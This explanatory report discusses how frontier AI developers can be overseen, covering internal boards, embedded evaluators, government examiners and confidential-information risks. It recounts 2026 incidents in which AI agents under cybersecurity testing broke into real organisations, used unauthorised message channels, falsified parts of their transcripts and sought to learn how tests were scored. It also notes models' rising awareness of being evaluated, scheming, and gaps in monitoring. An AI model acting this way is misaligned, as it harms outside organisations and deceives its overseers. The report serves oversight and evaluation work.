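# Oversight of AI developers from inside the firm, and regulators' access to confidential model information

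## What AI developers know that regulators do not, and who oversees them now

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Overseeing them means having someone other than the people building a model check whether it is safe to train, use and release. Most of the evidence for that check is inside the company, in the model itself, its training records, unpublished test results and logs of what went wrong. Developers also do much of the checking themselves (Kumari, *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, November 2026).

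A government that wants to supervise these companies therefore faces a dilemma. If its overseers see only what a company publishes, they have to take the company's word. If they see more, the information could also leak from them to a criminal, a competitor or a foreign intelligence service. Anthropic wrote in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that "we can't publicly share all the information relevant to our safety work", because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power and training. Withholding information that an attacker could use protects everyone, but withholding information that a competitor could use mostly protects the company. Only someone who has seen the material can tell which reason applies to a particular refusal.

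This is hard to escape because an overseer needs much of the same information a spy would want. According to The Decoder's summary, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, says that to investigate an AI incident thoroughly, independent researchers need to run every model involved, read complete transcripts of what the models did, interview staff and search the training data with automated tools. METR got part of this access in early 2026 for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Each participating company let METR use its most capable internal models and see their raw chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes out as it works), and shared unpublished facts about how it used and monitored AI internally. METR then wrote a private report for each company, and the companies approved which of the unpublished facts could go into the public report.

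### What there is to leak

Confidential model information means unpublished facts about a model and how it was made. The damage from a leak depends heavily on which facts get out.

Model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, are the worst thing for a developer to lose. Anyone who copies them, including a hostile state, can run the model without paying to train it, and the developer cannot take the copy back. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), a paper on placing outside evaluators in AI companies, points out that an attacker who compromises an evaluator's access might also remove a model's safety controls or plant a backdoor, a hidden weakness for later use.

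A thief who steals code and training methods still needs chips, data and time to produce a working model, but the theft gives away the developer's commercial lead. Code and methods are also harder to guard than weights, because a person can carry a good idea out of the building in their head. Charnock and colleagues separate the explicit knowledge in documents from tacit knowledge, such as how a company's engineers improve an AI agent (a system that carries out long tasks on its own). An evaluator working on site may pick up either kind by accident, from an overheard conversation or a talkative employee.

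A description of a company's security arrangements helps an attacker by showing where the defences are weak, but a safety overseer has to examine the same weak points. In March 2026 a METR staff member spent three weeks testing part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents, and found several weaknesses that the company had not known about. METR described one of them as "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. Until Anthropic fixed that weakness, knowledge of it would have been as useful to an intruder as to Anthropic.

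Some test results are more sensitive than others. If a result shows that an unreleased model can help someone break into computer networks, criminals can learn from it what to try, and competitors can learn how far ahead the developer is. The test questions also need protection, because a test loses its value once a model has trained on the answers.

Incident records can expose people unconnected to the developer. Anthropic withheld most of the transcripts from the incidents it disclosed in July 2026 to protect the organisations its models had broken into. But developers also have a self-interested reason to keep such files private. Charnock and colleagues recall that a US federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security consultant's report on a breach, and a developer could likewise be made to hand over an AI evaluator's notes. They think developers will largely have to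 accept this risk, since an assessment that could never find anything embarrassing would offer no assurance. That seems right, and it makes fear of embarrassment the weakest reason for secrecy mentioned here.

### Risk before there is a product

Regulators of most goods can wait until a product is released, but that may be too late for frontier AI because of internal deployment, which is a developer's use of a model in its own work, often before any public release. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) argued in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a primer from the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, that the most capable systems would always exist first inside the companies developing them, and that some might only ever be used there. They also conceded that outsiders knew very little about how companies used such systems, and called this a governance problem in itself.

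Internal use of a model, unlike a public release, gives outsiders no date and nothing to test. According to Charnock and colleagues, most outside evaluators have tested a version of the model through an external interface, sending it inputs and reading the outputs. Apollo Research, in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), objects that some of the most severe risks may arise long before such testing. For instance, a misaligned model, meaning one that pursues aims its developers did not intend, might tamper with the training of its successor. Much also depends on things outside the model, such as whether the company's monitoring covers every place where the model runs and how staff respond to warnings, and an outside tester cannot learn about these from a copy of the model. A developer could build a replica of its internal systems for outsiders to examine,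 but the real systems change constantly, and the outsiders would struggle to verify that the replica was accurate.

Apollo stands to gain from this argument, since it has been working to become an evaluator inside developers. People without that interest have reached a similar view. In *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, written for the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, Toh (2026) argues that safeguards must cover risky uses of advanced models behind closed doors as well as public releases. The events of summer 2026 provided a fairly clear example.

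### The incidents of July and August 2026

Three developers disclosed in July and August that their AI agents had got into other organisations' computer systems during cybersecurity tests. For oversight, when people found out matters more than the technical details.

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, over the weekend of 11 July. On 16 July, Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it. The company had reported the intrusion to law enforcement but did not know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. It also did not know which model had powered the agent, Axios reported in *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal alert on 19 July,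 three days after Hugging Face's announcement, led OpenAI staff to the agents' activity. They connected it with Hugging Face on 20 July, and OpenAI told Hugging Face and the public on 21 July.

Yet people at OpenAI had seen signs of this much earlier. In late May an internal team noticed agents reaching the internet without permission and using an unauthorised channel for messages. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the staff on call decided the test did not need to stop, as Axios reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). On 5 July OpenAI opened a security incident after an outage, but the leaders handling it did not understand what the agents' messages meant, and the tests resumed.

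OpenAI held the evidence but had not put it together, so a regulator who questioned its leaders in early July could have received an honest answer that was wrong. This complicates the dilemma, because the usual worry is that a developer conceals what it knows. To get a correct answer, the regulator would have had to read the logs or talk to the team that noticed the activity in May. Testing before release would not have helped either, since no such test was due for the model chiefly responsible, a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release to the public.

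OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic began the review on 23 July and by the next day had found three cases in which its Claude models had entered the systems of real organisations. The earliest dated from April. The review eventually covered 141,006 test runs. Anthropic notified the three organisations on 27 July and published its account on 30 July. By then it had reached two of them, and neither had noticed the intrusion. Anthropic itself had not known for up to three months, although the evidence was in transcripts it could have read at any time.

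Meta followed on 5 August. According to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), Meta said in a short statement that one of its models had exploited a weakness in another company's service after Irregular, an outside firm that runs cybersecurity tests for Meta, inadvertently gave the model internet access. Irregular had also been Anthropic's testing partner in the July cases, and it told Reuters that the problem was the same. One outside tester was therefore involved in incidents at two developers, which suggests that outside help can add risk as well as reduce it.

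According to these accounts, no regulator discovered any of the three developers' breaches. Afterwards, a group of Republican attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve its documents, Alabama's attorney general sent a subpoena in August, and California sued the company in November. ITPro reported in *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* that California's attorney general alleges the Hugging Face breach was one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control.

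The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models for the British government, had an incident of its own in the same weeks. Its tests sometimes run with the developers' filters against misuse switched off. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, its security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems on 28 July and found that agents under test had been taking unsanctioned action against real people and organisations since 25 July. AISI counted 19 such actions in 10 of 122 runs, nearly all by Anthropic's model Mythos 5. It stopped the runs within about an hour of the alert, and before publishing the report it notified GitHub, the code-sharing platform where much of the activity took place. The most serious attempts failed, and AISI found no resulting harm. The incident shows that privileged access brings hazards for an overseer, though it is not evidence about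 leaks, since no developer's secrets escaped. AISI acknowledged that it had been too slow to revisit its decision to allow internet access as models grew more capable.

### Three arrangements under one name

One response to the dilemma is to keep the information inside the company and have the overseer work there. People who propose this have at least three different arrangements in mind, and it helps to ask of each who appoints the overseer, who pays and who receives the findings.

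An in-house expert board is a committee or trust within the company's own governance that reviews safety decisions. Charnock and colleagues mention two existing bodies to which an evaluator could take a serious concern, OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Stix and colleagues proposed a more specialised one, an "Internal Deployment Overseeing Board", to supervise decisions about which models a company uses internally and on what terms. The company's own rules determine who sits on such a board, the company usually pays for it, and the board reports its findings to the company's directors and executives. Few additional people need to see confidential information, but the public learns only what the company or the board chooses to release and has to trust that it is accurate.

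An embedded evaluator is an independent outsider who works inside the developer with access to its systems, staff and documents. Advocates usually ask for employee-like access, comparable to that of the company's own staff doing similar safety work. At present the developer picks the evaluator, and the two agree the terms by contract. Anthropic pays the consultancy Accenture directly but has discussed pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money, as Tom's Guide reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic also says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess.

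Embedded evaluators can report their findings to the public, to the company or to both. METR, which began to receive employee-like access at Anthropic in October 2026, will publish the results of its risk assessments. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with the evaluators METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, but it will also publish. Arrangements also differ in who has editorial control, the power to decide what a published report says. When METR assessed the model Claude Opus 5.5, without pay, Anthropic had the chance to review and edit the summary, and METR approved the final text. Charnock and colleagues would leave editorial control with the evaluator and give the developer only a narrow right to remove sensitive details. The term "embedded" can also cover different levels of access. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat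 Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the November agreements but argued that they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September.

A government examiner is a public official with a legal right to inspect a company, sometimes from a permanent desk on its premises. The company cannot refuse. The government appoints and pays examiners, though it may recover the cost from the industry through fees. Examiners report their findings to their agency, which may or may not publish them. Nuclear power and banking already have such examiners. When the European Central Bank inspects a bank on site, for example, the bank must provide secured offices and a lockable room, and the inspectors can read the relevant systems but cannot alter them. AISI is a government body but not an examiner in this sense. It ran its July tests in its own research environment,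 as what it calls a "trusted testing partner" of the developers.

### How things stand in December 2026

In the United States, most oversight of frontier developers still depends on promises, including a voluntary accord that the heads of leading AI companies signed with President Trump in September. The European Union has binding powers under its AI Act. Some American states have passed their own laws. California requires frontier developers to send it regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, and Illinois requires large frontier developers to hire a third party for a yearly audit. Several competing bills and drafts in Congress, some with bipartisan support, include proposals for continuous independent evaluation and mandatory incident reporting. Democrats, who take control of Congress next year, want to pass safeguards, but AP found no clear consensus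 on what a final law would contain in *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). Lawmakers also have not agreed on whether it should override state laws.

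## The case for an expert board within the company

A company can set up an expert board without waiting for Congress, and the board can examine far more than a finished model. Its members can ask why the company chose a line of research, read a worrying test result on the day it comes in, and object to a model while engineers are still training it. A board with the power to stop a release can use it before the model harms anyone. The secrets the board reads also stay in an organisation that already holds them, which creates few new targets for spies. OpenAI's trouble in the summer of 2026 supports the case for such a board, because only someone inside the company could have connected the early warning signs in time.

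Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, in *How to design an AI ethics board*, give the example of an engineer who finds a severe safety flaw and whose boss threatens to fire them for speaking up. The engineer could go to an ethics board, where confidentiality would be "less of a problem" because the board is part of the company or works for it under contract. The authors add that this matters most when the spread of the information could itself cause harm.

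Gadinis (2026), who teaches law at Berkeley, adds a political argument in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*. Gadinis writes that since the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter* in June, every federal agency except the Federal Reserve answers to the White House. The head of a new AI agency would therefore work for a president who could fire them at will, and who had just posted that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. Gadinis would rather build on the safety systems that companies already have. DeepMind consulted more than thirty outside experts before releasing AlphaFold, its system for predicting protein structure, and their advice shaped the release. Microsoft's review of sensitive uses has handled more than 1,900 cases since 2019 and once rejected putting real-time facial recognition on police body cameras. This shows that an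 internal reviewer can turn down a product, but Gadinis names only that one refusal, so it is hard to tell how often this happens.

Gadinis does not think companies should be left to check themselves, though. He writes that no independent person verifies that their internal processes took place, and he wants a written standard enforced by a corps of auditors. His model is accounting, whose professional bodies founded a committee in London in 1973 to write international standards. Insiders ran it for decades. A reform in 2001 made its board members work full-time, give up their ties to accounting firms and draw their salaries from a foundation they did not control. Since 2009 securities regulators have been able to veto appointments to the board, but they have no other power over it. Under Gadinis's plan, a company's internal bodies would do the safety work and outsiders would certify it.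 This is a more modest case for in-house oversight than the one above, and it is easier to defend.

### How to design a board

Schuett, Reuel and Carlier divide the design of a board into five choices: its responsibilities, legal structure, members, decision-making process and resources.

A board could advise the directors, review releases and publications, help assess risks, check the company's risk management, interpret its ethics principles or take reports from whistleblowers. These jobs call for different people. Checking risk management, for example, takes specialist knowledge and a lot of time, so a part-time board of eminent outsiders may do it badly. A board could even make things worse if other teams assess risks less thoroughly because they expect it to catch mistakes.

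The choice of legal structure involves the hardest trade-off, between inside knowledge and independence. Employees who sit on an internal committee learn things easily and know how the company works, but management can fire them or dissolve the committee. In 2022, Twitter dismissed several members of its ethical AI team, all but closing it. A separate legal entity with its own contract is freer to object, but it relies on public information and whatever the company decides to share. The optimistic case for a board depends on having both inside knowledge and independence, but most structures offer more of one than the other.

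The board's independence also depends on how members are chosen and removed. The company normally has to pick the first members, but if those members choose their own successors, it cannot steer the board through later appointments. Removing a member should require a special majority and a serious reason, such as a breach of the board's code of conduct, and members should never be removed because management disliked a decision. Members also need time. The ethics board of Axon, the company that makes Tasers, had two official meetings a year, and a board on that schedule could hardly follow a model through training.

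If only the company can call an extra meeting, the board may be unable to respond in an emergency. Whether the board can enforce its decisions depends on where its authority comes from. A company that breaks a contractual promise to follow the board's decisions will typically owe compensation, but the board cannot make it comply. The board can typically enforce rights that come from the company's charter or from a special class of shares. A board without such rights can publish its objections, or its members can resign, in the hope that employees and the press will take notice.

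A board whose money comes straight from the company has reason to avoid offending it. Meta instead pays for its Oversight Board through a trust that it funds several years in advance. A subtler problem is that a company can mislead a board, even unintentionally, by sending papers late, leaving things out or burying important facts in long documents. Members can protect themselves by getting to know trusted employees and cross-checking what management tells them, which again takes time.

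### Auditors who report to the directors

A company's non-executive directors face the same difficulty, because they work part-time and learn most of what they know about the company from the executives they supervise. Schuett (2024), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, proposes a remedy common in other industries, which is a team that evaluates whether the company's risk management works. The team takes no part in building or selling the product and reports directly to the directors, not to senior management. If the chief risk officer tells the directors that a model's risks are acceptable, the head of internal audit tells them how far to trust the method behind that judgement.

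Auditors at an AI developer could ask why nobody had tested for a particular capability, sit in on discussions of test results and challenge convenient interpretations, or hire outsiders to try to breach the company's security. They could also check whether the developer was following its own safety framework, its policy on what safeguards it needs as its models become more capable. When Schuett wrote, the frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all contained commitments to pause if safeguards fell behind the models' capabilities. A pause would be extremely expensive, so the people involved have a strong incentive to conclude that the safeguards are good enough.

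In the OpenAI incident, when the staff on call let a test continue despite an alert, an internal auditor could have taken the decision to the directors. But the auditor would first have had to see why the alert mattered, and the leaders who handled the next warning sign did not understand it. Schuett accepts that the benefits of internal audit depend on whether individual auditors can spot problems. He also warns that it slows work down and that senior management can capture it.

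Researchers have associated internal audit in other industries with stronger controls and better fraud prevention. Some of that association may exist because well-run companies have good auditors, and fraud is easier to define than an unsafe model. Still, an internal audit team would cost less than most of the alternatives and would not give outsiders any access. Schuett found no public information indicating that any frontier developer had one.

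### OpenAI's committee and Anthropic's trust

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee began in 2024 as a group led by directors and the company's safety leaders. That autumn OpenAI turned it into a board oversight committee that could stop a model's release over safety concerns, as heise online reported in *OpenAI founds independent body*. Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, led it. The other members were Adam D'Angelo, a technology entrepreneur who had been an OpenAI director since 2018, Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general with expertise in cybersecurity, and Nicole Seligman, a lawyer who had worked at Sony.

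heise online questioned how independent the committee could be when all four members were also OpenAI directors. None of them was an OpenAI executive, however, so they could at least block a release without overruling themselves. The source of their information seems a bigger worry. Caputo (2024), in *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation*, traced the path that a warning had to take. OpenAI's Preparedness Team tested models for dangerous capabilities and reported to a Safety Advisory Group, which decided whether to pass a case on to the company's leaders and directors. The chief executive appointed the members of that group after consulting the board, they changed every year, and nothing in OpenAI's published framework protected them from removal. The committee could stop a release, then, but for its evidence it relied on people whom the chief executive had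 chosen.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust chooses directors rather than ruling on releases. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes a body of five trustees with no financial stake in the company. The trust holds a special class of shares that lets it elect and remove some of the directors, and eventually a majority of them. According to Anthropic, it reached a majority in 2026 with the appointment of Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, to the board, which now has seven members. The trustees serve one-year terms and choose their own successors in consultation with the company. Anthropic expects them to stay out of everyday decisions and deal with long-range questions, such as whether the company's leaders have an incentive to check future models for catastrophic risks before racing to market.

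The trustees cannot see everything either. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who advised the company on the design as outside lawyers, explain in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) that trustees may request any information reasonably appropriate to the trust's purpose. Anthropic may refuse for certain reasons, such as protecting customers' confidential information or avoiding clearly unreasonable expense.

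Anthropic's stockholders can change the trust with the trustees' agreement. They can also change it without that agreement if a large enough supermajority votes to do so, and the required supermajority rises as the trust gains power. The directors could also agree changes with the trustees until the trust gained the power to elect most of the board. Anthropic calls the stockholders' override a "failsafe" and the trust an experiment, which is a fair reason for not making the trust permanent at the start. But the override could also let investors, whose interests the trust is supposed to balance against the public's, take away its powers if enough of them agreed.

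*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, makes this point and also cites a passage in which Morley and colleagues write that the company and certain large, long-standing stockholders may enforce the trust. In context, the lawyers seem to mean that these parties can hold the trustees to the trust's purpose. That would not stop the trustees from electing whom they like, so the supermajority looks like the more serious weakness. In *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*, Yoshino and Lemos (2026) complain that the trust's governing agreement is not public and that the trust "operates in near-total opacity". Outsiders therefore have little way of knowing whether the trustees have ever used their position to change a safety decision.

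### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI promised President Trump that their companies would have a board committee of this kind, along with other checks. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is one page long and sets out four layers of control:

- Each company monitors its models during training and use for dangerous capabilities, in areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity, and makes sure that they do not break into other systems.
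- An internal team checks that the monitoring works and that staff fix any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
- An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from everyone involved and ensures that the company acts on them.

This is close to what Schuett recommended, but the four commitments don't specify who appoints the internal team or whether management can dismiss its members. They also let the companies decide what counts as an independent committee, so OpenAI could presumably put forward the one it already has. None of them requires a company to report anything to the public or the government. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord creates no common government-appointed auditor and sets no single testing method. Instead, the companies will meet regularly to agree on standards among themselves.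 International accounting worked in much the same way before the reforms Gadinis praises.

The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), describes the accord as voluntary and notes that Trump called it "self-policing". But the signatories accepted that lawmakers or regulators might later have good reason to make the four steps binding, according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

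### How earlier boards fared

Google announced an outside advisory council on advanced technology in 2019 and closed it a week later. Critics inside and outside the company objected to two members, the president of a right-wing think tank and the chief executive of a drone company. The episode is mostly a warning about appointments, since the council closed before anyone could learn whether Google would have listened to it.

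Axon's ethics board is a better test. It had operated for three years when, in June 2022, Axon announced plans for Taser-armed drones in schools without consulting it first. Nine of the eleven members resigned. An advisory board can advise only on the plans the company shows it, and the members who resigned gave up whatever access they had.

OpenAI's directors had much more power, because they sat on a nonprofit board that controlled the company and could fire the chief executive. On 17 November 2023 they fired Sam Altman on the grounds that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Within days he was back and the board was being replaced. Gadinis writes that the board, which was meant to be a check on its chief executive, "dissolved on contact with him". Schuett mentions reports that the directors believed Altman had withheld important information from them and even lied, but he advises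 caution because many details are not public. He also doubts that anyone can tell what an internal audit team would have changed. According to Caputo, almost half of OpenAI's safety researchers had left by October 2024.

This is the hardest case for supporters of in-house boards. The board had the legal power that critics usually say such boards lack, but its directors gave way after criticism within the company and a public outcry. The limit on their authority was therefore practical. Anthropic's trust has the same kind of power, though indirectly, and has not been through a public fight with the company's leaders.

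Meta's Oversight Board is the most encouraging example. Its members, who come from outside the company, decide whether Meta should remove or restore particular posts on Facebook and Instagram, and Meta has to comply. Yoshino and Lemos, who are both members, report more than 200 such decisions. The board has also made more than 300 nonbinding recommendations, and by its own count Meta has adopted about 75 percent of them in whole or in part. Yoshino and Lemos urge AI companies to create similar boards, with funding that the company cannot take back and members who serve fixed terms and can be removed only for cause.

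The comparison has limits. An order to restore a post has little effect on Meta, while an order to hold back a new model could make a developer lose its lead over a competitor. Yoshino and Lemos also want an AI board to publish its decisions with reasons, as theirs does. This is fairly easy for a decision about a Facebook post, but a board that blocked an unreleased model because of what it could do to computer networks might be unable to explain why without telling attackers something useful. Keeping secrets inside the company is one of the main attractions of an in-house board, but that secrecy also makes it hard for anyone else to check that the board is doing its job.

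### The employees' objection and two remedies

Some of the people best placed to judge these structures have said that they are not enough. On 4 June 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind published an open letter, covered by Computer Weekly in *AI firms can't be trusted to voluntarily share risk information* (2024). The employees wrote that AI companies have strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight, and said they did "not believe bespoke structures of corporate governance are sufficient to change this". They said the companies knew a great deal about the risks of their systems but had only weak obligations to share this information with governments and none to share it with the public. They added that confidentiality agreements prevented staff from raising concerns with anyone except the companies that might be failing to address them.

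The signatories wanted an anonymous way to raise concerns with the company's directors, regulators and an independent expert organisation, and they accepted that employees should try such a channel before going public. They rejected a system in which only the company hears the concerns. OpenAI replied that its staff already had an anonymous hotline and a Safety and Security Committee. It added that unauthorised disclosures could help malicious actors, and it mentioned countries that want to overtake the United States in AI. That risk is a reason to control who receives warnings, but it does not show that every recipient should work for OpenAI.

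Caputo thinks companies could partly correct the weakness by adopting protections used at independent government agencies. Governors of the Federal Reserve serve staggered 14-year terms, and a president can remove them only for cause. Caputo would give similar protection to members of OpenAI's internal safety groups, require the board to ratify their appointment, and pay for their work from a fund that does not depend on the company's growth. He concedes that this would slow decisions and that outside regulation would still be necessary.

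Caputo's proposal would help with the problem he identified, since people are more likely to pass bad news to the directors if they cannot lose their jobs for it. It would do less to prevent a repeat of November 2023, when the directors themselves lost their seats. If Gadinis is right about *Trump v. Slaughter*, which came after the proposal, the Federal Reserve is the only agency that still has the independence Caputo hoped to copy. The ruling concerns federal agencies, so a company could presumably still write such protections into its charter or contracts, but a later management might try to weaken them.

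Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat from Washington state, has proposed putting this structure into law. Under the framework for a National AI Charter Act that she released on 1 October 2026, every AI company would need a public charter to operate, much as national banks do. Each company's board would have seats for a technical safety specialist, a union representative and a public-interest advocate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). An independent chief safety officer would report to the board, and executives would certify every quarter, under penalty of perjury, that the company was meeting its safety obligations. Companies would have to renew their charters every ten years, and the government could revoke a charter for especially serious misconduct, as Common Dreams reported in *Under Jayapal Bill,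 Every AI Company Would Need a Public Charter*.

A developer could not abolish these seats after a quarrel, which addresses the main problem exposed by OpenAI's crisis. But three directors would still be a minority on a board of seven like Anthropic's, and only one would be chosen for technical knowledge of safety. Their influence would also depend heavily on who chose them. Jayapal evidently considers the seats insufficient, since her plan also includes round-the-clock federal oversight and government approval before the release of high-risk systems.

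The plan is some way from becoming law. Saxena (2026), in *Rep. Jayapal Proposes Glass Steagall-Style Split Between AI Infrastructure and Systems*, still described it as a framework on 4 December, and Trump has publicly opposed legislative restrictions on the industry. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, count 56 Democratic seats in the new Senate, too few to override a veto without Republican votes.

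## The case for independent evaluators working inside the company

A board that learns about its company mainly from executives knows roughly what they choose to tell it. Supporters of embedded evaluators want to solve this problem by placing people inside the company who are employed by someone else. Charnock and colleagues make the fullest case for this in a paper that the research organisation GovAI published on 21 September 2026.

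Their central claim, like Apollo Research's, is that some risks depend on a developer's live systems and habits, which outsiders cannot properly judge. The clearest example is monitoring, in which developers use AI systems to watch for bad behaviour by the AI agents that write their code and run their experiments. Using the best monitor for everything would cost too much, so companies tend to reserve strong monitors for the riskiest work and use cheaper ones elsewhere. Whether this is safe depends on how the company sorts the work, what it leaves out and how soon a person looks at a warning. OpenAI reported that less than 0.1 percent of its agents' traffic went unmonitored, yet the monitors that read agents' reasoning did not run on the cybersecurity tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in. An outsider with only the published figure would have had no reason to ask about those tests.

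Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the danger of losing control of a model depends on how carefully its developer trains it, how well people can see what it is doing, and whether the developer is willing or required to hold it back when something looks wrong. Most of this depends on the developer's conduct.

Having evaluators work on site can protect confidential information better than giving them remote access, although they will see and overhear more in the building. Remote evaluators need credentials that work over the internet. Charnock and colleagues point out that stolen credentials are one of the most common ways for attackers to break into an organisation, and that leaked keys can stay valid for months. On site, the developer can make evaluators use its own computers in its own rooms and keep a record of what they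 do. This is a good argument for on-site access when outsiders have to see the material, but a developer that would otherwise have shown them nothing does take on some extra risk.

Developers may also benefit, because an evaluator could find a weakness before it causes an incident. OpenAI said the Hugging Face incident had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research". If an incident did happen, evaluators who already knew the systems and had signed the contracts could start investigating at once.

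### The first two engagements

METR carried out the first embedded assessment in March 2026, when one person spent three weeks testing Anthropic's agent monitoring. The evaluator worked on the live system and found previously unknown weaknesses, one of which Anthropic fixed within 24 hours.

This is good evidence that an outsider can quickly find things that insiders have missed, though one person's work at one company cannot show how often that would happen. The assessment was also narrow. According to Charnock and colleagues, it addressed most of what they would want to know about which activity the monitors cover and how accurately they flag bad behaviour. But METR did not report testing what Anthropic's staff do after a monitor raises an alert, which was one of the steps that failed at OpenAI in June. METR and Anthropic had only tentative plans for a follow-up, and METR's public account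 mentions no formal way to escalate a concern if Anthropic had refused to fix something.

METR's next engagement, in July and August, came after the damage had been done. It went to OpenAI with Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, to investigate how the agents in the Hugging Face attack had behaved. The researchers planned two days on site but spent six, over three visits. Reuters reported in October that they received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps in the data.

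The small team had roughly 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries to review. They delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable and cost about $400,000 to run. They could not question the model involved or directly inspect data from OpenAI's infrastructure. By their estimate, the transcripts were missing about a tenth of the activity of the agents under review, and those agents had falsified some of what remained.

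Even so, METR and Redwood concluded that one of the agents' main aims had been to understand how the test's scoring worked, a motive that a test of the finished model would probably not have revealed. They also improved their evidence by noticing what was missing and going back for it, which is much easier for people in the building. Neither engagement provides much evidence on whether they could have prevented the attack by arriving in May.

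### Seven questions to settle in advance

Charnock and colleagues draw on these early engagements, and on inspections in other industries, to pose seven questions about what developers and evaluators need to agree on.

| Question | Options | What Charnock and colleagues recommend |
|---|---|---|
| What do evaluators examine? | Monitoring of internal agents; the agents' permissions and the security controls around them; model alignment | All of these as a minimum, then other areas such as the protection of model weights |
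| How do they gather information? | From systems, staff and documents | A combination, with access equal to that of employees doing similar work |
| How long do they stay? | A fixed period; until they have met agreed criteria; continuously | Continuously |
| When do they come? | When the developer invites them; on a schedule; after particular events; unannounced | Where a continuous presence is not yet possible, on a schedule and after serious incidents or major changes |
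| What terms do both sides agree? | Access rights; rules on security and information; independence; legal protection | Terms on each of these before work begins |
| What does the public learn? | Nothing; that an assessment took place; a summary; a detailed report | A detailed report at least every three months |
| Who hears about serious concerns? | Nobody in particular; a senior employee; the board or a similar body; a government body | A senior employee, then the board, and later government as a last resort |

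Some areas are more ready for outside evaluation than others. METR has shown that an evaluator can test monitoring, but as far as Charnock and colleagues know, nobody has tried an embedded assessment of the controls that confine agents. A developer may also hesitate to show anyone how those controls work.

Checking alignment might require evaluators to be present during training. A model can start to scheme, appearing to follow instructions while secretly pursuing another goal, and the visible signs may fade before training ends. While OpenAI was training its model o3, the rate at which the model mentioned that it might be under evaluation rose from 2 percent to over 20 percent. Someone who saw only the finished model would miss that change. Charnock and colleagues also propose that evaluators ask technical staff whether their current alignment methods will still work in three, six and twelve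 months and, if not, whether replacements will be ready.

Evaluators need several sources of information because each has blind spots. A document may describe a procedure that nobody follows. Employees know what happens in practice, but they may censor themselves in front of an outsider or move awkward conversations elsewhere. Testing the system directly avoids both problems, but live tests can set off false alarms and disrupt real work. Charnock and colleagues want developers to grant requests for further information by default and to give a specific reason for any refusal. Even when a developer refused, the evaluator could then report what was missing and why.

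A fixed visit is easy to plan but can end just as the evaluators find something interesting. The visit to OpenAI lasted six days only because OpenAI agreed to extend it from two. Evaluators could instead stay until they have answered a set of agreed questions, though the two sides may then disagree about when they have done so. Either way, the findings begin to go out of date when the evaluators leave, because developers keep changing their models, tools and monitoring. Charnock and colleagues therefore prefer a continuous presence. They acknowledge that evaluators who stay long may lose some independence, and suggest that colleagues outside the developer periodically review their findings.

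If evaluators cannot stay permanently, someone has to decide when they come. A developer that chooses the timing may invite them when it expects a good report, and one that knows the date can prepare for it. Unannounced visits avoid both problems but are hard to arrange when every visitor needs vetting, equipment and supervision. Calling evaluators in when something changes or goes wrong relies on the developer noticing. OpenAI's staff did not understand the warning signs in June and July, so they would probably not have called anyone.

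The contract protects both sides. Evaluators need a promise that the developer will not sue them for good-faith testing within the agreed limits, and they need to keep any legal right to blow the whistle. Developers need rules on what evaluators may take away and when they may go to work for a competitor. If developers make these rules too restrictive, for instance by controlling the evaluators' notes, the assessment may have no credibility.

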